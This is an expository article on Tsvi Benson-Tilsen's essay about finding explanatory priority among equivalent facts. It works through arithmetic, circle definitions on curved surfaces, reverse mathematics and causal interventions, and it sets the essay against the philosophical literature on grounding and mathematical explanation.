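# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Expanding the domain of discourse reveals structure already there but hidden"

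## Can one of several equivalent facts explain the others?

*Expanding the domain of discourse reveals structure already there but hidden* (2022) is a short essay on explanation by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher with a background in mathematical logic. He first completed it on 15 May 2022 and cross-posted it from his blog to the online forum LessWrong, where he writes as "tsvibt". He describes it as closer to research notes than to exposition, and warns that he may revise it and that his terms may change between essays.

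Tsvi Benson-Tilsen earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago, took leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley, and in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page. On Manifund's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page, he says he now works on enhancing human intelligence. The essay does not discuss AI.

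Someone studying an ecosystem or a mind, for example, finds many relationships at once and wants to know which of them explain the rest. Often there seems to be no basis for choosing, because each implies the others. Benson-Tilsen argues that an order among them often appears once the person considers a larger range of possibilities.

In logic, a statement's domain of discourse is the range of things it is about. The choice of domain can change whether the statement is true. For example, "every number has a half" is true of fractions but false of whole numbers. Benson-Tilsen's use of the term covers cases and possibilities as well as objects, and the domain can be widened by admitting more of these, assuming less, or adding causal factors. Two statements are equivalent when each implies the other under the assumptions being made. One fact has priority over another when it explains or underlies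 the other but not vice versa. Knowing that two facts are equivalent therefore doesn't settle which of them, if either, has priority.

### Multiplication and division

Benson-Tilsen's first example is a list of four facts: 3×4=12, 12/4=3, 4=12/3 and 12=4×3. Anyone who knows one of them can work out the others. He asks whether 12/4=3 because 12=4×3, or the other way round, and whether 12 is even because 4 is even or because 6 is. He allows that there may be no answer, and that proofs may connect the facts without putting any of them ahead of the rest. Later he says he feels that 3×4=12 is "somehow importantly prior" to 12/4=3, but he does not know how, and he invites readers to tell him.

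He does not try his own method on this example, so the following test is not his. It starts with the whole numbers, where 12/4=3 means that 3 is the only number that gives 12 when multiplied by 4. The multiplication fact follows immediately from the division fact. Going the other way requires an extra premise, that no other number multiplied by 4 also gives 12. This premise is easy to overlook because it always holds among whole numbers. The two operations already differ here, since any two whole numbers have a product while 13/4 has no whole-number value. But that difference does not separate 3×4=12 from 12/4=3, because both are true.

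The equivalence can fail in other number systems. In arithmetic modulo 12, as on a clock face, only the remainder after division by 12 counts, so 12 is the same as 0, and 3×4=0. "0 divided by 4" should be the number that gives 0 when multiplied by 4, but 0, 3, 6 and 9 all do so (the products are 0, 12, 24 and 36). The multiplication fact still holds, but the division fact has no definite counterpart, so the overlooked premise is false in this system. The premise is true in some other systems, such as arithmetic modulo 5. There, 12 is the same as 2, and 3 is the only number that gives 2 when multiplied by 4, so the two facts are equivalent again.

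The test shows that the equivalence depends on a premise that can be false, which the whole numbers concealed. It is much weaker evidence about which fact explains the other. Whenever a division fact of this kind holds, the matching multiplication fact holds too, but the converse can fail. So if a fact explained whatever it implied, 12/4=3 would explain 3×4=12, which is the opposite of what Benson-Tilsen feels. Recovering his order requires a further principle that the widening alone does not supply, such as that the fact needing fewer assumptions explains the one needing more. That principle has some appeal, since a product that exists in every such system can hardly owe its existence to a quotient that sometimes does not exist.

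The result also depends on how the domain is widened. If we widen the positive whole numbers to the positive fractions, every quotient exists, just as every product does. We can even define multiplication using division, by taking a×b to be a divided by 1/b, so that 3×4 is 3 divided by 1/4, which is 12. Here, neither operation is obviously more basic than the other.

### Equivalent facts simply stand together

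One response to the list of four facts is that nothing remains to explain once someone has proved them equivalent. On this view, an explanation accounts for why one thing happened and not another, so there is nothing to explain when two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances. Some philosophers express such cases with "just is" statements. For example, for a gas to be hot just is for its molecules to have high average kinetic energy, and nobody needs a further reason why the two go together. Agustín Rayo, in *Absolute Generality Reconsidered*, gives "just is" statements an important role. He also rejects the idea that a true sentence has to match a "metaphysical structure" in reality, which could have made 3×4=12 more basic than 12/4=3. He is not writing about Benson-Tilsen's question, but his approach fits this answer well.

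Other philosophers allow explanations to run in both directions. Elizabeth Barnes (2018), in *Symmetric Dependence*, points out that the number six would not be what it is if it did not come after five, or if seven did not come after it. On some views of what numbers are, then, each depends on its neighbours. Barnes claims that philosophers have assumed with very little argument that dependence runs only one way, and that this assumption rules out too many serious theories. She does not insist that any case of mutual dependence is real. She also says she cannot make sense of two things each being prior to the other. Someone who follows her can therefore accept that equivalent facts depend on one another and still deny that any of them comes first.

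Naomi Thompson defends mutual dependence more directly in *Metaphysical interdependence*. One of her examples, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014), has the same form as Benson-Tilsen's arithmetic. Density is mass divided by volume, and Thompson suggests that an object has its density partly because of its volume, and its volume partly because of its density. The encyclopedia also reports Alexander Skiles's reply that the number of things that are Socrates and the number of members in the set containing only Socrates determine each other too, yet the set clearly has one member because there is one Socrates. So being able to calculate each quantity from the other doesn't prove that each explains the other.

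### The order is already there

As his title indicates, Benson-Tilsen thinks the structure exists before anyone widens the domain, and widening reveals it. A reader commenting on the essay offers a helpful comparison from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Young children tend to confuse the height of water in a glass with its volume. The confusion does no harm as long as every glass has the same shape, because the two rise and fall together. When an experimenter pours the water into a taller, thinner glass, the height increases but the volume stays the same. The difference between height and volume existed before the thinner glass revealed it.

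The belief that mathematical facts have an explanatory order is very old. Aristotle distinguished proofs that only establish a fact from proofs that also give the reason for it. He thought the second kind better, and required its premises to be prior to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces this distinction to the nineteenth-century mathematician Bernard Bolzano, who built a theory of ground and consequence on it. It also describes an objection by Proclus, an ancient commentator on Euclid, who came close to Benson-Tilsen's method by testing a proposed explanation against a case that lacked it. Euclid proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by extending one side and using the exterior angle. Proclus argued that the exterior angle cannot be the reason, because the angles have the same sum in a triangle whose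 sides nobody has extended.

Philosophers today call this sort of non-causal explanation "grounding." Their standard example is Beijing and {Beijing}, the set whose only member is Beijing. On the usual view, the city and the set exist in the same possible circumstances. Yet most people who consider the question judge that the set exists because the city does, and not the reverse. If they are right, even necessarily equivalent facts can leave something to explain. *The Problem of Extra Mathematical Explanation* uses the name "backing realism" for the general position that explanations rest on objective, one-way relations of dependence, and says that philosophers of scientific explanation broadly accept it.

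The judgment about Beijing may have another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on grounding mentions a proposal by Kristie Miller and James Norton that explains that judgment without supposing that grounding exists. Benson-Tilsen's feeling about 3×4=12 may also have another source, since schools usually teach multiplication before division, and that alone might make multiplication seem more basic.

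Benson-Tilsen adds to this tradition a way of looking for the order. He summarises it in another essay, *The Lion and the Worm*, which asks what distinguishes parasites from predators and in which he notices himself producing circular chains of "because". He writes there that one can reveal causal relations, one-way implications and the strength of relations by considering "more causal elements, fewer assumptions, and more cases". The 2022 essay has an example of each. He considers more cases when he takes four equivalent definitions of a circle from the flat plane to curved surfaces. Reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, works with fewer assumptions. A person who throws water on a sidewalk to find out whether wetness causes rain or rain causes wetness adds a causal element.

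### The order belongs to the setting someone chose

One can accept everything that widening the domain turns up and still doubt that it was there beforehand. Victor Gijsbers (2017) comes close to this view in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*. He begins with an example from the philosopher Mark Steiner, who compared two proofs that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2. One proof checks the formula for n=1 and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The other starts with the sum written forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the n columns adds up to n+1, so twice the sum is n(n+1).

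Steiner held that only the proof by columns explains the result. Gijsbers agrees, because a reader who understands that proof can change the sequence and see how the total changes. For example, if the sequence is changed to the odd numbers 1+3+5+…+(2n−1), each column adds up to 2n, so the total is n². The proof by induction does not show how the total would change. A mathematical object could not have had different properties, so varying it means replacing it with another object from some domain. This is very similar to Benson-Tilsen's method of considering more cases. But somebody has to choose the domain, and Gijsbers complains that Steiner never made clear which one counts. Gijsbers concludes that the direction of a mathematical explanation does not depend on the objective structure of mathematics. He does not consider this a defect, because he finds the same subjectivity in causal explanation.

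A common test for the direction of explanation has a similar problem. Under this test, F explains G if G would have been false had F been false, but F would still have been true had G been false. These conditions are hard to interpret when F is 3×4=12, which could not have been false. One remedy is to represent the two facts as variables in a model, change one from outside the model, and see whether the other changes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mathematical explanation points out, whoever sets up the model has already decided which variable depends on which, so the one-way result is built in.

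Prime numbers show how much can depend on such decisions. The mathematician Courtney Gibbons (2021), in *What is a prime, and who decides?*, found that algebra textbooks disagree about the definition. Some call a whole number prime if it has exactly two positive factors. Others call it prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides one of the numbers multiplied. For whole numbers above 1 the definitions are equivalent, and Gibbons asks which of them is what a prime really is and which is only a consequence. She then looks at wider systems, including the numbers of the form a+b√−5, with a and b whole. There 6 is both 2×3 and (1+√−5)×(1−√−5). The number 2 cannot be broken down any further, yet it divides the second product without dividing either of the numbers in it, so it satisfies a natural extension of the first definition and fails the second. In systems of this kind, any number that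 satisfies the second definition also satisfies the first, as *prime element of a ring* confirms, so the implication now runs only one way, as Benson-Tilsen would predict. Gibbons nevertheless reports that she is no closer to knowing what a prime really is. She concludes that mathematicians keep revising their framework as they go.

A comment under her column, by someone who studies loops, sharpens the difficulty. Mathematicians often describe loops as groups without associativity, the rule that (ab)c=a(bc). Groups have several equivalent definitions, but the proof that they are equivalent uses associativity, so dropping the rule gives different objects depending on which definition one starts with. In this case, the choice of definition partly determines what the widening reveals.

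Another comment under the column suggests how someone who believes in a real order could reply. It quotes the mathematician Harold Edwards on why Leopold Kronecker preferred to build his theory on greatest common divisors rather than primes. Whether a number is prime can change when the number system grows. For example, 5 is prime among the whole numbers, but equals (2+i)×(2−i) once i, the square root of −1, is available. Greatest common divisors, suitably defined, stay the same. If some facts hold in every extension and others do not, that difference is hard to attribute to anyone's choice.

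### What divides the three positions

In the grounding literature, a one-way implication doesn't show which fact explains the other. If the truck is red, then something is red, and here the fact that implies the other also explains it. The order is reversed for Beijing and {Beijing}, the set containing only Beijing. If we don't assume that every object has such a set, the city could exist without the set, but the set couldn't exist without the city. The set's existence therefore implies the city's, but is explained by it. The existence of a square and the existence of a rectangle with equal sides can't serve as an example, because each implies the other. Benson-Tilsen's method can uncover implications of both sorts, so a further principle is needed to determine which way the explanation runs.

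It also matters whether different ways of widening a domain agree. Clock arithmetic separates multiplication from division, but the positive fractions do not. If most reasonable widenings gave the same order, that would favour Benson-Tilsen, while regular conflicts would favour Gijsbers. There may be no widest domain to appeal to, since Rayo has given up his earlier belief that an all-inclusive domain exists. A defender of bare equivalence can also ask whether statements that stop being equivalent in a new setting are still the same statements. Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this point, writing that such statements have received their new meaning through "some unexplained but hopefully not completely arbitrary process".

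## The circle: four definitions that separate on curved surfaces

The circle is the example that Benson-Tilsen works out most fully. He takes a smooth closed curve in the flat plane and gives four conditions, any one of which makes it a circle:

- Equidistance: some point is equally far from every point on the curve.
- Constant curvature: the curve bends at the same rate everywhere.
- Greatest area: no other curve of the same length encloses more.
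- Symmetry: a continuous family of isometries carries the curve onto itself. An isometry is a motion of the surface onto itself that preserves all distances, such as a rotation of the plane.

Benson-Tilsen's wording of the symmetry condition contained a slip. He required all the isometries that preserve the curve to form a connected group, one in which any motion can be changed gradually into any other. A reader pointed out that reflections also preserve a circle, and a rotation can't be changed gradually into a reflection within the group. Benson-Tilsen agreed and proposed requiring only that the group contain a connected subgroup, such as the rotations about the centre.

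Benson-Tilsen then asks why a wheel rolls. One answer is that rolling requires symmetry, the rim is symmetric because it has constant curvature, and it has constant curvature because its points are all equally far from the axle. The constant curvature could equally be explained by the rim enclosing the greatest area for its length. In the plane each condition implies the others, so there seems to be no reason to prefer one explanation over another. He adds that the questioner may instead have wanted to know why the axle stays level. Equidistance answers that directly, since the axle's height is always the length of a spoke.

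### Why the conditions agree in the plane

For any two points in the plane, and any direction at each, some isometry carries one point and direction to the other. Most of the equivalence between the definitions follows from this. If a curve has constant curvature, its starting point, starting direction and curvature determine the rest of it. So an isometry that carries one point of the curve to another, and lines up the curve's directions there, carries the whole curve onto itself. Moving the second point along the curve gives a continuous family of these isometries, so the curve meets the symmetry definition.

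A continuous group of isometries that keeps a closed curve in place must consist of rotations about a single point, because sliding would carry the curve away. Rotations preserve distance from that point, so symmetry implies equidistance. Finally, if all points of the curve are equally far from some point, rotations of the plane about it can carry any point of the curve to any other, so the curve bends equally everywhere, which completes the cycle.

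The greatest-area definition needs a different argument, which is easier to make by looking for the shortest curve around a given area (the isoperimetric problem). In the plane the two problems are equivalent, since any figure can be enlarged or shrunk. Pushing a small stretch of curve outwards lengthens it by roughly its curvature times the area gained. Suppose the curvature is 2 in one place and 1 in another. Pulling the curve in by 0.01 units of area where the curvature is 2 shortens it by about 0.02 units, and pushing it out by the same area where the curvature is 1 lengthens it by only about 0.01. The new curve encloses the same area with less length, so the original was not the shortest. A shortest curve must therefore have constant curvature, and in the plane that makes it a circle.

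This does not yet prove that circles are best, because there might be no shortest curve. *The Isoperimetric Problem on Surfaces* (Howards, Hutchings and Morgan, 1999), which Benson-Tilsen cites, says that some early mathematicians overlooked this gap, and gives two proofs that avoid it. One shows that the regular polygon has the shortest perimeter of all n-sided polygons enclosing a given area, and then approximates other curves by polygons.

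### The same conditions on other surfaces

Benson-Tilsen next widens the domain from the plane to surfaces in general, measuring all distances along the surface. He finds that the four conditions are equivalent again on a round sphere. The equivalence holds because a sphere, like the plane, has isometries that carry any point and direction to any other.

The greatest-area definition needs rewording for the sphere, however, because every closed curve there has two sides, and even a tiny crinkled loop has nearly the whole sphere on one of them. Counting only the smaller side does not fix this. On a sphere of radius 1, whose equator is about 6.3 long, a wavy curve of length 7 can cut the surface exactly in half. Half is the most area a smaller side can have, so the curve meets the definition without being a circle. The isoperimetric version, that no shorter curve encloses the same area, does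 work.

Benson-Tilsen imagines a curve of constant curvature that starts near a corner of a cube. Three square faces meet there, so the angles around the corner add up to 270° instead of 360°. If the curve goes round the corner without being centred on it, it crosses itself and closes only after four laps. Its distance from the corner keeps changing, and it does not bound a single region. It also can't have continuous symmetry, because a cube has only finitely many isometries, so constant curvature is the only one of the four definitions it satisfies.

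A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. Its outer equator has constant curvature and is symmetric, because turning the doughnut about its axis carries the equator onto itself. But the equator encloses no area, since cutting along it leaves the surface in one piece. Its points also aren't all the same distance from a single center. From any point off the equator, the shortest path to it runs straight round the tube and ends at one particular point, so every other point on the equator is further away.

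A curve can enclose the greatest area for its length without being equidistant from any point. Suppose two towers of radius 1 and height 100 stand on flat ground with their axes 3 apart, and a circle of radius 3 surrounds them both. The circle encloses an area of about 1,285, including the towers' roofs and 1,257 from their walls. No shorter curve encloses as much, because projecting a curve onto the ground never lengthens it, and on flat ground a circle encloses the most area for its length. But someone walking from the middle of the circle to a point behind a tower has to go round the tower, so the middle is not equally far from every point on the circle, and no other point is either. The circle has constant curvature but no continuous symmetry, since rotating the ground would move the towers.

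The cone is the one surface where Benson-Tilsen makes a mistake. He says that some curves of greatest area on a cone are both symmetric and equidistant, while others are equidistant but not symmetric. The second kind would be a round loop beside the tip. On a cone rolled from a half-disc of paper, the angles around the tip add up to π, or 180°. A circle of length 10 around the tip is 10/π, or about 3.2, away from it and encloses about 15.9. A round loop of length 10 beside the tip encloses 10²/4π, or about 8.0, as it would on flat paper. Small adjustments cannot increase the area of this second loop, so it is a local maximum, but the circle around the tip encloses twice as much. Howards and colleagues prove that on an ordinary cone the horizontal circle around the tip is the shortest curve enclosing any given area.

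In general, if the total angle is θ, a loop of length L encloses L²/(2θ) around the tip and L²/(4π) beside it. These are equal only when θ is 2π, which is the flat plane, so no cone has best curves of both kinds. Inserting an extra wedge of paper makes θ larger than 2π, and the surface buckles like a saddle. With a total angle of 3π, a loop of length 10 around the tip encloses only 5.3, so the loop beside the tip is now the better one.

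The table also includes an egg. All the points at a fixed distance from a spot on the egg's side form a loop that bends unevenly, because the surface curves more sharply towards the pointed end.

| Surface and curve | Equidistance | Constant curvature | Shortest for its area | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane or round sphere: circle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cube: off-centre curve round a corner | no | yes | no | no |
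| Torus: outer equator | no | yes | encloses no area | yes |
| Two towers: circle round both | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cone, angle π: circle round the tip | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cone, angle π: circle beside the tip | yes | yes | no | no |
| Saddle cone, angle 3π: circle round the tip | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Egg: loop around a spot on its side | yes | no | no | no |

### Which implications survive

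Symmetry implies constant curvature on every surface. Suppose a continuous group of isometries preserves a curve that does not cross itself. If the isometries fixed a point of the curve, they would also preserve the curve's direction there. An isometry that fixes a point and a direction at that point, and does not reflect the surface, moves nothing. So the isometries must move every point along the curve, and they carry each point to every other. Because they preserve distances, they also preserve the curve's rate of bending, which is therefore the same at every point.

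Symmetry also implies equidistance if the isometries leave some point p fixed. If an isometry carries x to y and fixes p, then p is the same distance from x and y. Benson-Tilsen thinks this argument works on the sphere and the plane but not on the torus. He is right, because a fixed point must exist whenever the curve bounds a disc.

The proof uses the Euler characteristic, which is the number of corners minus edges plus faces when a region is cut into triangles. A disc can be treated as a single triangle, so its Euler characteristic is 3−3+1=1. The isometries carry the disc onto itself, making it flow like water swirling in a basin. By a theorem of Poincaré and Hopf, a flow that stays within such a region must have a still point if the region's Euler characteristic is not 0. The disc therefore has a still point, which is p. On the plane and the sphere, every closed curve that does not cross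 itself bounds a disc. The equator of the torus does not bound a disc, and the rotations of the torus move every point on the torus.

He also wonders whether the curve contains every point at that distance from p or only some of them. It contains all of them, as long as the surface has no holes or edges that could interrupt a shortest path. Each point at that distance is then the end of a shortest path from p. The isometries can turn any direction at p into any other, so they carry the end of one such path to the end of any other.

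Benson-Tilsen writes that greatest area "sort of implies constant curvature". The argument about pushing one stretch out and pulling another in works on any smooth surface, provided the curve is free to move. Howards and colleagues explain the exception on a cylinder, where the shortest single loop around a large area may wrap round until it presses against itself. The loop is straight where it touches itself and bends at a constant rate elsewhere. If several loops are allowed, the shortest boundary on a cylinder of radius a is a round circle for areas up to 4πa² and two separate belts for larger areas.

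Some surfaces have no shortest curve enclosing a given area. Spinning the graph of y=1/x about the x-axis makes an endless, narrowing horn, and the further along it a band of that area lies, the shorter the band's edges are. Even when the answer looks obvious, proving it can be hard. On the bowl z=x²+y², the shortest curve is a horizontal circle, but nobody proved this until 1996.

The other implications fail. The egg shows that equidistance does not imply constant curvature, and the cube shows that constant curvature does not imply symmetry. These are the two steps in the explanation of why a wheel rolls, and they work in the plane only because the plane has so many isometries. Benson-Tilsen also asked whether a circle has constant curvature because it maximises area, or the reverse. On curved surfaces, maximising area implies constant curvature, with the exceptions above, but constant curvature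 does not imply maximal area. Neither maximal area nor symmetry implies the other, since the towers have one without the other and the saddle cone has the opposite combination.

### Do other surfaces explain anything about the plane?

Someone who thinks equivalent facts leave nothing to explain can accept all this and reply that it concerns only eggs and cubes. Mark Steiner's 1978 account of explanatory proof offers an answer. Steiner held that a proof explains when it depends on a property that distinguishes its object from others in the same family, and changing that property produces a proof of a related theorem.

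Hafner and Mancosu (2005), in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, illustrate this with his proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But the prime factor 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². Replacing 2 with other whole numbers shows that the square root of a whole number is always either whole or irrational. The proof also shows why √4 is different. Since 4 contributes two factors of 2, the prime factor 2 occurs an even number of times in both a² and 4b².

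We can prove that a circle in the plane has constant curvature by rotating the plane about the centre, or by writing the circle's points as (r cos t, r sin t) and calculating a curvature of 1/r. The proof by rotation still works on other surfaces wherever the surface can turn about the centre, and on an egg we can see which step fails. The proof by rotation is explanatory by Steiner's test, and the other surfaces help to show why.

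The calculation passes the same test if we vary something else. Stretching the circle into an ellipse (a cos t, b sin t) gives a curvature of ab/(a² sin² t + b² cos² t)^(3/2), which is constant only when a=b. The essay *explanations of mathematical explanation* objects more generally that every proof depends on properties specific to its objects, so Steiner needs a narrower idea of which properties count. Gijsbers's complaint about the choice of domain applies here too. All four conditions fail as soon as the circle is stretched into an ellipse, so ellipses can't be used to order them.

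A different change to the plane does separate some of the definitions. Suppose we measure distance as a taxi would on a grid of streets, by adding the east–west and north–south parts. The points at distance 1 from a given point then form a diamond with a perimeter of 8 and an area of 2. A square with sides along the streets has the same perimeter but an area of 4. The equidistance and greatest-area definitions therefore pick out different shapes, as they did around the towers. Constant curvature, however, has no obvious counterpart in the taxi version.

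Hafner and Mancosu also argue that some explanations do not involve varying anything. Their example is Ernst Kummer's 1835 test for whether an endless sum of positive terms aₙ is finite. The sum is finite if Bₙ·aₙ/aₙ₊₁ − Bₙ₊₁ approaches a positive limit, and, surprisingly, the Bₙ can be any positive numbers. In a similar test, they had to be the reciprocals of terms whose sum was already known to be finite. In 1916, Alfred Pringsheim offered a proof to explain why this restriction was unnecessary. If the reciprocals of the Bₙ have a finite sum, the restricted test applies; if not, one can convert the Bₙ into numbers that satisfy the restriction. Since the Bₙ are arbitrary, they have no distinguishing property for Steiner to vary.

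Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, accept that varying the object is informative but deny that it makes a single proof explanatory. They start from the rule c²=a²+b²−2ab cos θ for a triangle, where θ is the angle opposite c. A right angle makes the last term vanish, which proves Pythagoras's theorem, while an obtuse angle makes c² larger than a²+b². It takes both proofs to explain why right-angled triangles differ from obtuse ones. By the same reasoning, comparing the plane with an egg explains why equidistance brings constant curvature on the plane but not on the egg, which is a different question from why it does so on the plane. Michael Resnik and David Kushner go further, and hold that proofs differ only in how many such questions they help to answer.

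This objection is right about what the comparison explains, but the proof by rotation doesn't need the comparison. It relies on a fact about the plane alone, that it can turn about any point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marc Lange holds that when a result has a striking symmetry, an explanatory proof derives it from a similar symmetry in the set-up. His account fits this proof without any family of surfaces, since the curve is the same at every point because the plane is the same in every direction.

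The other surfaces are therefore better seen as evidence about the plane than as part of the explanation. They show which premise lets us derive a circle's symmetry and its equidistance from each other in the plane. Because the derivation works in both directions, they don't prove that symmetry is more basic. Anyone who thinks it is still has to suppose, as with multiplication and division, that what holds under fewer assumptions explains what needs more.

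## Dropping axioms and adding causes

Reverse mathematics ranks theorems by how much one has to assume to prove them. Benson-Tilsen's example is the statement that Gödel's completeness theorem is equivalent to the Jordan curve theorem, while the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is strictly stronger than both. The theorems have little in common on the surface:

- Gödel's completeness theorem: if a set of sentences does not lead to a contradiction, some mathematical structure makes them all true.
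- The Jordan curve theorem: a closed curve in the plane that does not cross itself divides the plane into exactly two regions.
- The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem: every infinite sequence of real numbers that stays within fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges to a limit.

Benson-Tilsen writes that his statement would be meaningless in a standard strong set theory, because all three theorems follow from that theory's axioms. More exactly, the first half would be trivially true and the second half false. "A implies B" fails only if A is true and B is false, so any two statements that follow from the axioms, such as the Jordan curve theorem and 2+2=4, imply each other.

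An informative comparison needs a weaker theory, called the base theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) describes an old example from geometry. The parallel postulate and Pythagoras's theorem imply each other, given Euclid's other axioms. This equivalence is not trivial, because both statements are false in some geometries where the other axioms are true. According to Eastaugh's *From foundations to applications* (2026), a base theory must be too weak to settle the statements being compared but strong enough to prove them equivalent.

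### The base theory and two stronger systems

The usual base theory is RCA₀, short for "recursive comprehension axiom". It deals only with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, so mathematicians encode everything else in those terms. For example, they represent a real number by a sequence of fractions that converges to it. The axioms of RCA₀ are the basic rules of arithmetic, a limited form of induction, and the principle that a set exists if a computer program could decide what belongs to it. The program may consult sets that already exist.

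All these axioms are true in a mathematical world that contains every whole number but only the computable sets. Logicians call a world a model of a theory if the theory's axioms are true in it. Dropping axioms widens the domain in Benson-Tilsen's sense, because the remaining axioms have more models.

WKL₀ adds one axiom to RCA₀, weak König's lemma. The lemma is that if a tree has infinitely many points and each point branches at most two ways, the tree contains a path that never ends. Following such a path requires always choosing a branch that continues forever, and no program can recognise those branches in every tree. The logician Stephen Kleene constructed a computable infinite tree with no computable endless path, so the lemma is false in the computable model.

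The completeness theorem relies on a tree of this kind. In a list of all the sentences of a language, a left turn at the nth step means accepting the nth sentence, and a right turn means rejecting it. A branch ends once a proof no longer than the branch shows that its choices contradict one another or the original sentences. If the original sentences are consistent, the tree is infinite. An infinite path through it then accepts or rejects every sentence without contradiction, and logicians can build the required structure from these choices. Simpson's *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic* (2006) shows that the completeness theorem also implies weak König's lemma over RCA₀, so the two are equivalent. *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020) lists the Jordan curve theorem as another equivalent, which confirms the first half of Benson-Tilsen's example.

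ACA₀ strengthens RCA₀ by adding the principle that a set exists whenever one can define it using arithmetic and phrases such as "for every whole number" and "for some whole number". Some of these sets are not computable. If we number all computer programs, for example, one such set contains the numbers of the programs that eventually halt. Deciding which numbers belong to this set is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

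### Why the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is stronger

The usual proof of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem works in ACA₀. It repeatedly halves an interval and keeps a half that contains infinitely many terms of the sequence. A half contains infinitely many terms if, for every position in the sequence, some later term lies in it. This condition refers only to whole numbers, so ACA₀ supplies the sets the proof needs.

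For the converse, assume RCA₀ and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. Let f be a function that gives a different whole number for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consider the sums

c_k = 2^(−f(0)) + 2^(−f(1)) + … + 2^(−f(k)).

The sums keep increasing, but they never pass 2, because each power of ½ appears at most once and 1+½+¼+… is 2. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, some subsequence of the sums converges. Since the sums only increase, the whole sequence converges to the same limit, c.

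Anyone who has c can find out whether f ever takes a given value n. They compute the sums until c_k is less than 2^(−n) below c. If f took the value n after that, the sum would rise by 2^(−n) and exceed its limit, c, which is impossible. So they only need to check f(0) to f(k). Suppose f begins 2, 0, 5 and c is 1.3. The first two sums are 0.25 and 1.25. To check whether f takes the value 4, they need a sum less than 2^(−4), or 0.0625, below 1.3. The second sum is 0.05 below 1.3, and neither 2 nor 0 is 4, so f never takes the value 4.

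A program that can consult c can therefore decide which numbers are values of f, and the axioms of RCA₀ then imply that the set of those values exists. Simpson shows that ACA₀ is equivalent to the statement that this set exists for every f. For example, a computer can run all programs side by side and let f list them in the order in which they halt. The sums are then computable, but a program that could consult their limit could solve the halting problem. So the limit doesn't exist in the computable model, and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is false there.

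We still need to show that WKL₀ is not enough, which requires a model of WKL₀ in which the theorem fails. A set is low if the halting problem for programs that can consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. No program that consults a low set can solve the ordinary halting problem. If one could, then some program consulting the set could also solve the halting problem for programs that consult it, which Turing's argument rules out for any set. In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that every computable infinite tree of the kind described above has a low endless path.

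One can build the model by starting with the computable sets, choosing an infinite tree, and adding a low path through it along with everything computable from that path. This introduces new trees, but a more general form of the theorem provides paths through them that keep the whole collection low. Repeating this step gives every infinite tree in the collection an infinite path. The result is a model of WKL₀ in which no set solves the halting problem. The completeness theorem and the Jordan curve theorem are true in this model, while the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is false, so Benson-Tilsen's example is correct.

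We can also use models of this kind to test a proposed explanation, as Proclus tested Euclid's use of the exterior angle. The Heine–Borel theorem states that if a sequence of open intervals covers the line from 0 to 1, finitely many of them already cover it. Eastaugh notes that mathematicians historically proved it using principles about the existence of limits. But the theorem is equivalent to WKL₀, so it is true in the model just described, where the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is false. The stronger Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is therefore not needed to make the Heine–Borel theorem true.

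The original puzzle remains within each level, since the completeness theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, for example, are equivalent over RCA₀, and RCA₀ gives no reason to put either first. Eastaugh considers such equivalences explanatory because they uncover a structure that "supports (and is supported by)" a theorem, a relation that holds in both directions. But he doubts that equivalent theorems always have the same content. To an analyst, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem hardly means the same thing as a statement about paths through trees.

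### The wet sidewalk

Observations can also leave the order of causes undetermined. Benson-Tilsen compares the theory that rain wets the sidewalk and wetness makes people slip with the theory that slipping wets the sidewalk and wetness causes rain. Both can fit the same records, though the second is absurd.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The sidewalk is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of other days, and someone slips on 50% of days when it is wet and 10% of days when it is dry. A typical 1,000 days would look like this:

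| Weather and sidewalk | Someone slips | Nobody slips |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet | 135 | 135 |
| Rain, dry | 3 | 27 |
| No rain, wet | 35 | 35 |
| No rain, dry | 63 | 567 |

The backward theory can start from the slips, which happen on 236 days. The sidewalk is wet on 72% of those days and 22% of the others, and it rains on 79% of wet days and 4.5% of dry ones. Multiplying 0.236, 0.72 and 0.79 gives about 0.135, which matches the 135 days in the first row, and the other rows match too. Both theories fit because rain and slipping are connected only through wetness. When the sidewalk is wet, the chance of a slip is 50% whether or not it rained.

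Benson-Tilsen does not mention a third theory that fits the records equally well, in which wetness causes both rain and slipping. The records exclude a theory in which rain and slipping are separate causes of wetness with no other connection. If that theory were true, people would slip equally often on rainy days and other days, but they slip on 46% of rainy days and 14% of others.

His remedy is to throw water on the sidewalk. This is an intervention: it sets wetness from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves every other causal relation alone. If someone wets the sidewalk every day, the theories predict different results:

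| Theory | Chance of rain | Chance of a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → Wet → Slip | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Slip → Wet → Rain | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Rain ← Wet → Slip | 0.79 | 0.50 |

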